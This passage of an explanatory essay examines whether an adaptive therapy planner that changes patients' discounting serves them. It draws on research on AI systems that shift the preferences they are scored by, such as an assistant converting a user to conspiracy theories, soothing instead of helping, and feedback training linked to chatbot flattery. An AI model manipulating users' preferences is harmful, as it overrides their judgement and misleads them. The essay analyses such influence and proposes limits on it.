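A trial of the planner needs a carefully designed comparison group. Brown, Bickel and colleagues argue that a control task should match the exercise in effort, frequency and how much people expect to improve. BiotechHunter's *Episodic Future Thinking to Improve Management of Type 2 Diabetes*, a registry entry, describes a trial with such a design that enrolled 137 people and finished in April 2025. Three times a day, an app or message prompted one group to imagine future events and the other to think about short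 health stories.

Epstein and colleagues' app sent each person about 190 prompts, but the group that imagined the future logged in 218 times on average, compared with 137 for the control group. The first group therefore had more contact with the programme as well as a different exercise. People who logged in more often also lost more weight, but their discounting did not fall any more than other people's, so frequent use may simply have been a sign of commitment.

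An adaptive planner makes matching harder because it sends each patient a different number of messages. The developer could pair each patient with someone in the control group who receives reminders at the same times. A third group could receive the imagining exercise equally often but at random times. If patients under the planner did better than this third group, the timing helped. To separate the exercise from its timing, the developer would also need a fourth group that receives plain reminders at random times. If the third group did better than the fourth, the imagining helped.

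The next step is to estimate how much of the extra exercise came from the change in discounting. Suppose imagining the future lowers ln k by 0.5 more than the reminders do, and among patients in the same group, each further drop of 1 in ln k is associated with 0.4 more sessions a week. The change in discounting then accounts for 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 sessions a week. If the total gain was 0.8 sessions a week, the other three quarters came from something else.

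This calculation can still mislead, because the developer chooses which group patients are in but not how much their k falls. Patients determined to recover may imagine more vividly and also exercise more. Measuring discounting first and counting sessions over the following weeks would at least rule out that exercise caused the change in discounting. The developer could also compare several versions of the imagining task. Versions that lower k more should also produce more sessions, and if they don't, discounting is probably not the reason the app works.

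If the effect on health were the 0.15 standard deviations estimated above, such a trial would need about 750 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. The number of sessions may respond more strongly than blood sugar, which would allow a smaller trial.

Finally, the developer would have to turn the app off and keep measuring for months. If sessions and discounting both return to their old levels, the app helped only while patients were using it. If patients continue to exercise but their discounting returns to its old level, they may be exercising out of habit or because their shoulder has improved. If they exercise less than patients who never had the app, it has left them worse off, even if it recorded many sessions while it was running.

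## Whose preferences decide whether the change was good?

Suppose a physical therapy app does well in such a trial. Its patients exercise more, discount the future less even when they aren't using it, and say a year later that they are glad they used it. Their approval is weaker evidence than it seems, because the app changed the standard by which they judge. Patients who have come to care more about the future will tend to approve of whatever made them care, and someone whom a feed has turned into a conspiracy theorist may be just as grateful for the feed.

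*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If its developer trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than improving her diet. Alice ends up truly satisfied with a way of eating that would have horrified her at the start. To judge whether the assistant served her, we have to choose between her original preferences and her later ones.

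### A model in which the person's rewards can change

An ordinary MDP has one reward function. Carroll and colleagues describe cases like Alice's with a Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP), which has a separate reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), for each cognitive state θ. A cognitive state covers anything in the person that affects how they rate what happens, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The DR-MDP contains a set of states S, a set of actions A and a set Θ of cognitive states. Its transition probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) give the chance that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.

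The same event can therefore have several scores, and the best policy under one reward function may be terrible under another. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

Treating θ as part of the state and writing one reward function that depends on it does not remove the ambiguity. The designer must still decide whether the person before the step, the person after it or some other version of the person should score the step. Carroll and colleagues prove that the DR-MDP reduces to an ordinary MDP once the designer has chosen a rule for scoring whole histories, but choosing that rule is the hard part.

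One definition of influence compares a policy with the inaction policy, under which the AI always does nothing. The natural reward evolution is the probability of each sequence of the person's cognitive states under inaction. A policy influences the person's rewards if it changes those probabilities. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best under it influences the person's rewards. This definition includes side effects, so an AI can have an influence incentive even if nothing in its training singles out the person's preferences as a target.

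### The conspiracy theorist and the poet

In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes Bob a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original views. The original Bob scores a step with conspiracy theories at −100 and a step without them at 10. The converted Bob scores them at 100 and −100. Over ten steps, the totals are:

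| Who scores the steps | AI always does nothing | AI always shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| The original Bob scores all ten | 100 | −1,000 |
| The converted Bob scores all ten | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bob scores each step as he is at the time | 100 | 800 |

In the last row, the first act of influence scores −100 and each later one scores 100. Influence has a lower total than inaction over one or two steps, but a higher one over three (100 compared with 30). An AI that maximises this total over three or more steps will convert Bob, even though he strongly objects when it starts.

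If the original Bob objected so strongly to conversion, perhaps he should have given it a much lower score. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores to get his way, and the two could keep changing their scores to override each other forever.

The second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is about a reluctant poet named Derek. His greatest ambition is to write poetry, even if it would not make him happy. He does not pursue it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Living as a poet changes his preferences, so that he is averse to it and scores each further step at −10. An AI that acts on Derek's original preferences will make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he becomes.

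A third case has the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores the nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule that uses only the numbers can do both. A developer needs to know something else about the two changes, such as whether one works by misleading the person.

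### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table gives the best policy under each for Bob and Derek.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Bob | Derek | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Favours changing people into versions that give higher scores |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts him | Makes him a poet until the last step | Ignores any objection that the change removes |
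| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Can block growth or cause lasting misery |
| Natural-shift reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Can't help people improve on their natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, provided the AI doesn't alter how they evolve | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | May leave the AI little to do |
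| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone, but keeps him converted if he already is | Makes him a poet | Misses delayed harm and limits what the AI can achieve |
| Privileged reward | One chosen set throughout | Depends on the set | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose the set |
| Unanimous improvement | Every set the person could come to have | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

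Real-time reward scores each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment, yet it can favor a plan that every version of the person opposes. Suppose the original person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the changed person scores them at 25 and 20. Both prefer inaction. Over ten steps, inaction earns 50, while influencing the person for nine steps and then stopping earns 185. The AI changes the person only because the changed version scores both options higher.

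Final reward removes even the initial penalty for converting Bob, because the converted Bob scores his own conversion at 100. The AI therefore converts him even if it plans only one step. In Derek's case, the AI keeps him writing until the last step and then stops. Derek then regains his old ambition and, in retrospect, approves of a life he hated while living it. Chatbot training in which people rate finished answers resembles this objective, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chatbots flatter.

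An AI that optimizes for a person's initial preferences may try to stop those preferences from changing. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a player likes delivering plates and would come to like delivering onions after trying it. A robot that serves the player's initial taste would stop them from putting an onion in the pot, even when adding it would raise the team's score. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate a similar effect across a population. Each person has an assistant that learns their values with a delay and pulls them back towards what it has learned. When that pull is strong and fixed, people adapt too slowly as society changes around them. Retraining the assistant may not help someone like Bob, who would ask to remain a conspiracy theorist.

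The natural-shift objective allows the changes a person would have gone through anyway. It resembles one term of the penalty on preference shifts that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested in recommenders. The objective fails in Derek's case because, without the AI, he would have stayed ambitious and idle, and would have wanted the poetry.

Some proposals give priority to what a person would want if they knew more and thought faster. No real person reaches that condition, so a developer has to guess what such a person would say.

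Carroll and colleagues propose a rule of unanimous improvement called ParetoUD. A policy qualifies only if its expected total reward is at least as high as the inaction policy's under every reward function the person could come to have. From the qualifying policies, the AI picks one that no other can improve on under one of these reward functions without doing worse under another. The rule never adds scores from different reward functions together, so they don't need a common scale.

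The rule permits some influence. In one example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher each prefer their own career, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either career. It may not nudge Diana, because the tired Diana objects. Under each of the other seven objectives, the best policy can be worse than inaction for at least one version of the person.

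### How far ahead the AI plans

Under real-time reward, the AI does not convert Bob if it plans fewer than three steps ahead. But Carroll and colleagues find that the planning horizon affects influence in three ways, and that shortening it does not always help.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. An AI trained to plan five steps ahead cannot discover a manipulation that takes ten.

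A longer horizon can also make influence worthwhile when it lowers reward at first and raises it later, as with Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove this for cases with two reward functions, one irreversible change and no chance events. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, an AI that maximises real-time reward over a long enough horizon will always make the change.

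An AI that plans only one step ahead can miss the later harm of its influence. For example, it will choose clickbait because clickbait wins a click now, even though it makes the reader lose trust in later recommendations. According to Carroll and colleagues, this problem was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning horizons.

One of their constructed cases shows all three effects. Doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influencing the person loses 10 on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, with the reward falling by 1 each step after that. The AI cannot change the person's preferences with a horizon of one step, and with two to five steps it can but would earn less in total than by doing nothing. Influence earns more than doing nothing with a horizon of 6 to 15 steps, and less again at 16. A cautious designer who cut the horizon from 20 steps to 10 would therefore create the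 incentive to influence the person that they were trying to prevent.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. A recommender may pick each video by predicting how long the user's whole session will last. It appears to make one choice at a time, but if its developer keeps retraining it on the results, it can converge on the policy a long-horizon planner would choose.

### The patient's stated goal as judge

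Behavior Model Reinforcement Learning uses a privileged reward. The AI is rewarded when the patient reaches their stated goal and penalized when they disengage, whatever the patient thinks at the time. The AI therefore gains nothing by making the patient easier to please, which is an advantage over real-time and final reward. But by Carroll and colleagues' definition, the AI still has an influence incentive whenever the patient will act only with help, because the best policy is then to change the patient's discount factor or burden.

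For the patient three steps from recovery in the earlier example, whether exercising is better than giving up depends on which discount factor is used. With the original γ of 0.5, exercising is worth −0.50 to the patient and giving up is worth 0.33. When the app raises γ to 0.7, the values become 1.24 and 0.54. Exercising therefore leaves the patient 0.83 worse off than giving up by the old discount factor, but 0.70 better off by the new one.

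The DR-MDP objectives, as Carroll and colleagues write them, don't capture this disagreement because they add up rewards without discounting. Three sessions and a recovery are worth 10 − 3 = 7, while quitting is worth 1. A developer who used those formulas unchanged would be deciding in advance that the patient's impatience doesn't count. To judge whether raising γ was good for the patient, we have to score the whole plan with each γ, as above.

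Behavior Model Reinforcement Learning can never do better than inaction when judged by the patient's original parameters. Its patients already choose what is best by those parameters, so if altering the parameters changes a patient's behaviour, the new behaviour will be worse by the original parameters unless the patient was indifferent. The planner therefore fails the test of unanimous improvement in nearly every case where it has an effect. Cash is an exception because it changes what the patient receives.

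The patient's later approval doesn't settle the matter either, even though the change didn't produce it in this case. Each intervention lasts one step, so after one session the patient is two steps from recovery with their original γ of 0.5. Continuing is now worth 1.00 and giving up 0.33, so they are glad to be there, but partly because they have already finished the first session. When they were three steps away, the patient could have predicted that gladness and still judged that it wasn't worth the effort.

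Anyone defending the planner therefore has to argue that the patient's stated goal has more authority than the patient's choices. This is plausible for a healed shoulder, which few people regret having. Derek is a harder case. He has a stated ambition and does not act on it, which is how Nofshin and colleagues describe a person who needs help. A planner that gave priority to his ambition would count his life as a poet as a success. It has no term for how the goal feels once a person reaches it. It also applies the same penalty to a patient who gives up and to one who reconsiders and decides that a stiff shoulder is tolerable.

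### Is steep discounting a mistake?

If a low discount factor is an error, a planner that raises it corrects the patient, much as a persuader does by supplying a true success rate. Preference reversal is the clearest evidence of error. Someone who sets out for a goal and then stops at a distraction they had already considered and rejected has gone against their own judgement, even though nothing has changed except the date. In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz asked why people save too little for retirement and then regret it. As Carroll and colleagues recount, Strotz traced this to non-exponential discounting and suggested that people either bind themselves in advance or make only plans they will follow.

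This argument doesn't apply to the patients in Behavior Model Reinforcement Learning, who discount exponentially and so never reverse.

Regret is more common than reversal, but it is weaker evidence that the original choice was a mistake. Anyone who discounts the future at all may later wish they had done the exercises, because by then the effort would be in the past and the benefit in the present. They could feel this regret even if they had a good reason to skip the exercises.

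People's stated aims are a third kind of evidence. In *What I Really, Really Want*, Engelen and Ivanković describe people who want a healthier life but are too sluggish to go for a run. If these people are really committed to that aim, they are failing to satisfy their "true preferences". Their commitment matters because it is easier to tell a physiotherapist that you want to recover than to exercise for an hour. A patient who says they want to recover but skips the exercises may be weak-willed, or may have said what they thought they ought to want.

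However, Tannira and Bettencourt derive a rule for when impatience is rational. A person should wait as long as the reward grows faster than they discount it, and take it when the two rates become equal. Suppose a reward starts at zero and grows by the same amount each year, and the person discounts it at a constant 5% a year. Between years 15 and 20 the reward grows by 33%, more than the 28% needed to justify waiting, so the person waits. Between years 20 and 25 it grows by only 25%, so they take it at year 20. Similarly, a patient whose shoulder improves quickly at first and then slowly may be right to stop.

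Uncertainty about the reward has a similar effect. In the model, a return that grows by 6% a year on average, with a volatility of 30%, is worth only 1.5% a year to someone with moderate risk aversion. People close to subsistence can barely save, because they need what they have today. Standard methods would assign them a very high discount rate even if they cared about the future as much as anyone. An app that raised their γ would push them to give up necessities.

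Uncertainty about the risk of waiting can also explain the hyperbolic curve, as Sozou proved, but it does not justify preference reversal in someone who learns from experience. The person with a k of 1 prefers 15 in twelve days to 10 in ten days. If that k reflects this uncertainty, then ten days without a loss are evidence that the risk is low. Updating on that evidence reduces k to 1/11. The 15, now two days away, is worth 15/(1 + 2/11) = 12.7, so the person should keep waiting. Someone who still applies a k of 1 and takes the 10 has ignored the evidence, unless some new danger has appeared. Tannira and Bettencourt also acknowledge that they did not derive quasi-hyperbolic present bias.

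A planner therefore has better reason to treat present bias as an error than to treat a low exponential discount factor (γ) as one, but Nofshin and colleagues' planner models only the low γ.

A person might also discount steeply because they care little about the future, rather than because of an error or a response to risk. They may know the odds and keep to their plans. To call their discounting a mistake, we would need to show that people ought to care equally about every part of their lives, which is a philosophical claim.

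### Which self has authority?

Parfit doubted that anyone can take a timeless view of their own life, because every evaluation comes from a particular moment. Carroll and colleagues describe two theories he discussed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to the self-interest theory, people should do what is best for them in the long run, even against their present desires. According to the present-aim theory, they should act on their present aims and give no special weight to aims they will have later. The self-interest theory would support raising a patient's γ, while the present-aim theory would support leaving a consistent but impatient patient alone.

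An AI that follows the present-aim theory has no stable goal when it can change a person's aims. An assistant that kept asking Derek what he wanted now would push him into poetry, let him stop when he was unhappy, and push him again when his ambition returned. A defender could reply that present aims may include concern for one's future self, so Derek might not want to become miserable, even for poetry. That reply works only for people who have such concern, and the steep discounter may not.

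The philosopher L. A. Paul questions whether people can judge some changes in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that a transformative experience, such as falling in love for the first time, teaches people something they could not have learned without it and alters their core preferences or goals. In the 2014 talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul imagines a one-time chance to become a vampire. All your friends have become vampires, and they tell you it is the best thing ever. Their testimony has the same defect as a satisfied user's review, because it comes only from people who have already changed.

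According to Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, Paul proposes that discovering what one's choices and new preferences are like is valuable, even when they bring hardship. But becoming a conspiracy theorist also involves this kind of discovery. Paul's defenders could answer that the value comes from living with one's own choice, and Bob did not choose. An AI that changes someone without asking removes the choice that was supposed to make the change worthwhile. Many of the changes a therapy app makes are also too small to raise this problem, since most adults already know what it is like to be a little more patient.

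The legal scholar Cass Sunstein helped develop a more practical test, which asks whether an intervention makes people better off "as judged by themselves". The change to Bob would pass this test. In *Freedom, Transformative Experiences, Law, and Testimony*, Sunstein and Paul (2024) give two reasons for deferring to people in this way: it respects their judgement, and they are in a special position to know whether a choice improved their lives. But in *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) discusses the worry that a person may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values.

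In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) accept that the test gives no unique answer for transformative choices, because people might be happy with either outcome. They suggest that measures of welfare might decide such cases, although the two lives may be hard to compare on one scale. For a shoulder patient, welfare could mean pain and mobility, which a clinician can measure without relying on the patient's new preferences. It is less clear what to measure for Bob.

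Pettigrew proposed two ways to include more than one self. The first, from the 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, is to decide by a weighted average of what one's past, present and future selves value. In Bob's case over ten steps, converting him would be justified if the converted Bob's values had more than about 35% of the weight. For the patient three steps from recovery, the intervention would be justified only if the patient's values with the raised γ had at least about 54%.

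Carroll and colleagues regard this as a significant step forward but see problems with the weights. If people reassess the weights at every decision, their plans may become inconsistent. The original Bob's score of −100 may already reflect how little he cares about the happiness of a future conspiracy theorist, in which case a low weight would count the same attitude twice. Pettigrew could give little or no weight to selves produced by manipulation, but that requires a separate account of what counts as manipulation. The weights do at least make disagreements explicit, since two people who argue about the therapy app can see that they differ over whether one number is above or below 54%.

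The second proposal is a stricter version of Sunstein's test, in which people must approve of the nudge both before and after it. Bob's case would fail because he objects beforehand. Carroll and colleagues explain that their rule of unanimous improvement extends this idea to an AI that acts over many steps. One objection is that requiring approval beforehand forbids changes people would later be grateful for, such as Diana's workout. Pettigrew's version can allow some of these changes because it uses a person's overall judgement, which can give weight to other times in their life. Diana may not want a nudge now but still agree that, all things considered, she would like the trainer to get her off the couch.

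The two tests can therefore disagree about someone with present bias. Such a person sets out for the goal, wants to stop when the distraction is in reach, and is glad afterwards if something kept them going. They approve before and after, so an app that lowers their k at the moment of temptation could pass Pettigrew's test. It would fail unanimous improvement if the tempted self counts as one of the versions who must agree. A consistent patient with a low γ, however, never wanted the goal enough to pursue it, so they have no earlier plan for an app to help them keep.

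## What limits can be placed on such a planner?

A patient who is impatient but consistent may never approve of an app that raises their discount factor, so approval can't be the only test of what the app may do. The developer can also restrict what the planner changes about the person, how it makes those changes, and how large they can be, and the law sets further limits.

### Four limits inside the system

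A developer can forbid the AI to alter the patient's goal, as Nofshin and colleagues do by modelling it as a fixed state. To check that the limit holds, the developer needs a record of the goal from before the patient used the app, and later measurements of how much the patient wants it. The measurements are needed because the patient's desire for the goal can change even if the recorded goal does not. For example, an exercise in imagining recovery may make the patient care more about recovering.

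The patient should still be able to change the goal, for instance after deciding that a stiff shoulder is tolerable. But if the app asks "Is your goal still realistic?" after every bad session, some patients will choose an easier goal, and the AI will receive its reward sooner. To avoid this, a physiotherapist could handle goal changes outside the app.

A second limit is a fixed list of interventions that specialists have approved. Approval means little unless someone has measured how each intervention affects every decision parameter, including those it was not meant to change. Interventions can also act differently in combination. A specialist may approve 20 messages one at a time, but an app that sends one a day for ten days can choose among about ten trillion sequences. If a language model writes the messages, the list contains only categories such as "encouraging message", and a message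 in that category could work by flattery or guilt.

The developer can also subtract a penalty from the AI's reward for each intervention. In Nofshin and colleagues' simulations, the penalty was so low that, if we ignore discounting, the AI would make up to 100 extra interventions to prevent one disengagement. To set the penalty properly, the developer would have to measure how much an unwanted change harms the person. If the penalty is flat, so that raising γ by 0.3 is penalized no more than raising it by 0.05, the AI will choose the larger change whenever the smaller one might not work. A penalty that grows with the size of the change would correct this. The developer could also cap the number of interventions, and the cap would apply however much reward the AI could gain by exceeding it.

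Finally, the developer can allow only interventions whose effects fade, and check that they do by measuring γ and burden after the app has been off for some weeks. Suppose an exercise raises γ by 0.3 for a day and 2% of the rise remains. The remaining 0.006 is far too small for a trial of one session to detect, but if the remainders add up, 50 exercises raise γ permanently by 0.3. Fading also doesn't undo what the person did in the meantime. A patient who exercised has lost only an hour, but someone who signed a loan agreement still owes the money after the effect fades.

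### Limits on how preferences may change

Kanwal and Tran propose limits on the change in preferences itself. In their framework, the AI tries to improve a person's well-being, which it can only estimate. It may use only policies that satisfy constraints called meta-preferences. They describe preferences as layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. They write θ_t for all the layers at step t, and s_t for the person's situation and beliefs.

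Their constraint on inner coherence limits conflict between the layers:

J_coh = D_coh(θ_0, s_0) + γ × D_coh(θ_1, s_1) + … + γ^T × D_coh(θ_T, s_T) ≤ ε_coh.

D_coh measures how strongly the layers disagree about what to do, and ε_coh is the conflict the designer will tolerate. γ is the designer's weight on later conflict, not the patient's discount factor. Kanwal and Tran suggest the Jensen–Shannon divergence as one measure for D_coh. It can be scaled to run from 0, when two layers recommend the same actions equally often, to 1, when they never recommend the same action. Suppose a patient would exercise on 20% of days if guided only by their wants, and on 90% if guided only by their values. The divergence is then 0.40. If the app makes the sessions pleasant enough to raise the first figure to 60%, the divergence falls to 0.09.

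The divergence would fall to 0 if the app instead talked the patient out of caring about recovery, so that acting on their values would also mean exercising on 20% of days. The constraint favors agreement between layers, regardless of which layer changes. It also counts conflict that the AI did not cause. Without discounting, the untreated patient's divergence totals 40 over 100 days, so a strict tolerance could rule out even doing nothing.

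The constraint on reflective endorsement concerns how the person later judges what happened:

J_refl = D_refl(τ; θ_T) < ε_refl.

Here τ is the whole history of the interaction, and θ_T is the person's preferences at the end. D_refl is high if the person, looking back, would have preferred another readily available course.

An AI can satisfy this constraint by causing the endorsement itself. The converted Bob is delighted to be a conspiracy theorist, so his D_refl is 0. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the result depends on when he is evaluated, and mention requiring endorsement over a period instead. That would help with Bob only if the period began before his conversion. An app can also produce endorsement without changing what anyone wants. People regret a choice when they compare it with alternatives they know about, so a patient who never hears of an easier treatment has less to regret.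 A developer could partly guard against both problems by describing the user's history and the alternatives to similar people who have never used the app, and asking whether they endorse what happened.

### Bounds on divergence

The constraint on bounded influence compares the AI's policy π with a baseline policy π₀. At each step, Kanwal and Tran measure the distance d between the person's expected preferences under the two policies:

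Δ(t) = d(expected θ_t under π, expected θ_t under π₀).

A policy must satisfy two bounds:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step.

For example, suppose θ contains only the discount factor γ, and the baseline is an app that does nothing. The patient from the earlier example needs γ to rise by 0.27 when they are four steps from recovery and by 0.13 when three steps away, and then needs no more help. Each rise lasts one step. The designer sets δ_max at 0.3 and B at 0.35.

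| Steps from recovery | Rise in γ above the baseline | Within the per-step bound of 0.3? | Running total | Within the total of 0.35? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.27 | Yes | 0.27 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.13 | Yes | 0.40 | No |
| 2 | 0 | Yes | 0.40 | No |

Every step is within its bound, but the plan as a whole exceeds its own. An AI that checked its budget only at each step would help with the first session and then have 0.08 left when it needed 0.13. The patient would be stuck at three steps and would have borne the burden of a session for nothing. The AI therefore has to check the whole plan before it starts.

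Because the total adds up the gap at every step, it depends on how long a change lasts as well as how large it is. A permanent rise of 0.05 in γ exceeds the budget at the eighth step. A small lasting improvement therefore uses more of the budget than a single large boost, although many patients would prefer the improvement. The total also depends on the length of a step. The same permanent rise exceeds the budget on the eighth day if each step is a day, but in the eighth hour if each step is an hour.

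Kanwal and Tran introduce the per-step bound to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline instead. With these numbers, γ could move from 0.17 below the baseline to 0.17 above it in one step, a change of 0.34, without violating either bound. To limit speed, the designer would also have to bound the change from one step to the next.

A measure based on expected preferences also misses changes that cancel out on average. If a policy is equally likely to raise or lower a person's γ by 0.2, the expected γ stays the same and the measured distance is 0. Averaging the distances for each possible outcome would give 0.2.

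### Choosing the baseline

The same plan can pass or fail depending on the baseline. Suppose that without the app, a physiotherapist would have phoned the patient on both difficult days, and each call would have raised γ by 0.2 for the day. The app's rises of 0.27 and 0.13 each differ from that by only 0.07, for a total of 0.14, so the plan now passes easily. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline varies, and suggest that the baseline for an AI tutor might need to be a human tutor rather than no tutor.

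They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. If an app helped someone lose their craving for alcohol, that change would use up its budget. For similar reasons, they consider a requirement of unanimous improvement over inaction too conservative to be much use.

A baseline can also hide influence. Kanwal and Tran distinguish the AI's actions from the design of the interaction, which includes how an app presents information and frames options. If the baseline is the same app with its interventions switched off, the design affects both sides of the comparison and its effect cancels out, so an app whose screens made everyone impatient would show no divergence.

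Nobody can observe how the same person would develop under both policies. Kanwal and Tran suggest that, when preferences are hidden, a designer can compare the choices people make in a fixed situation. For γ, that could mean giving app users and a control group the same choices between money now and money later. This comparison gives a group average, so a bound that holds on average may fail for a particular patient.

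The AI's actions must also not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences, and the AI should keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want. The rule about errors prohibits inventing a success rate, but it still allows steering. In the earlier example, the prosecutor's investigation doubles convictions compared with a complete one, yet the judge's beliefs are more accurate after it than before. The expected squared error of her probability of guilt falls from 0.21 to 0.15.

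Kanwal and Tran leave the distances, tolerances and baselines open, and present the framework as a starting point rather than a tested method.

### Removing the incentive to change the person

Another approach ensures that the AI gains nothing by causing the change, without limiting the change's size. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses the term "delicate state" for a part of the world that deliberate action can easily damage and for which it is hard to write a good reward. Its example is political beliefs. The paper favors giving an AI no incentive to affect such beliefs over having a designer specify the right ones.

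They draw the AI's situation as a diagram in which arrows show what causes what. When the AI makes a single decision, it can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. A recommender's choice of clip affects the viewer's tastes, which affect later clicks, which are the reward. The path-specific objective removes this chain from the calculation. It scores an action a by

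the return if the AI takes action a, while the delicate state develops as it would have under a default action.

The designer can estimate that development by simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how the state usually changes, or assuming the state stays the same.

In Farquhar and colleagues' simplest experiment, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. It earns 1 by taking the long path and 10 by taking the short one, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent does this and earns 10. The researchers treated the person's position as a delicate state and scored every action as if the person were still on the path. Under this scoring, pushing the person gains the agent nothing, so it takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. It responds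 to changes in the delicate state but does not cause them in order to benefit.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the objective on simulated readers who became more interested in whatever topics a recommender showed them. It slowed but did not stop the drift in the readers' preferences, and did not meaningfully reduce accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the system's side effects are unlikely to be harmful. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and describe proving it as an open problem. Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot determine how much of an action's effect travels along one path, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions.

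### Why a therapy planner needs a different version

A path-specific objective, applied unchanged to a therapy planner, would stop it from intervening. If the developer treats γ as delicate and holds it at its current value of 0.5 for the patient three steps from recovery, the AI has to score an exercise that raises γ as if γ had not risen. Under that scoring, the patient skips the session with or without the exercise. The exercise only lowers the AI's score, so the AI never uses it. The same happens if the developer holds burden fixed, because the planner helps only by changing the person's decision parameters.

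A developer could instead keep only the paths that the patient has agreed to. Suppose the app can send one of two messages. The first cuts the burden of a session from 1 to 0.5. The second cuts it only to 0.8 but also makes the patient feel guilty about quitting, which lowers the worth of disengaging from 1 to −1.

| | Value of pursuing the goal | Value of giving up | Value of giving up if the AI must ignore guilt |
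|---|---|---|---|
| First message | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Second message | −0.15 | −0.33 | 0.33 |

Both messages would get a real patient to exercise, so an ordinary planner would send whichever carried the smaller penalty. If the developer treats the value the patient places on disengaging as delicate, the AI must predict that the second message will fail, so it sends the first. The developer could protect the patient's desire for the goal or trust in the app in the same way.

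This works only for routes that the developer has included in the model. If the first message also causes guilt that the model leaves out, the patient will still feel it. The method also cannot justify the decision to leave the path through γ open. Specifying the right discount factor for someone is at least as hard as specifying the right political belief, so permission to use that path has to come from the patient.

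### What the EU prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans two forms of harmful influence. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out the conditions for each ban, all of which must be met for it to apply.

The ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) covers placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative ...". It applies only if the techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm to someone, or be reasonably likely to.

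The ban on exploitation, in Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". It applies only where there is distorted behaviour and significant harm, but the person's ability to make an informed decision need not be impaired. According to the Commission, these social and economic situations include extreme poverty and can include temporary unemployment or heavy debt. The Commission excludes loneliness, which can affect anyone, but exploiting it may still fall under the ban on manipulation.

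For a planner, much depends on what counts as significant harm. The Commission's factors include the harm's severity, duration and reversibility, how its effects accumulate, and how vulnerable the affected people are. Injury can qualify, but bruises and temporary discomfort usually do not. The Commission also considers how many people a system affects, but the effect on each individual must be significant. Changing a person's preferences is not a harm in itself under this test, so it counts only if it leads to significant harm.

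The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which has open aims, uses accurate information and leaves people able to judge for themselves. Even hidden techniques can be lawful if people consent to them, as in the Commission's example of a language course that uses subliminal methods with its users' free and informed agreement. Subliminal techniques may also be used in psychological treatment or physical rehabilitation if the provider follows medical law and standards, including getting the patient's explicit consent.

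A more permissive example from the Commission is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The ban does not apply to it because the stress of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. The Commission does not mention consent in this example. On this reading, a hidden planner falls outside the ban if it does no significant harm, even if its users would not have agreed to the change.

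### The position in late 2026

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and penalties for breaking them since 2 August 2025, according to the Paul, Weiss law firm alert *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

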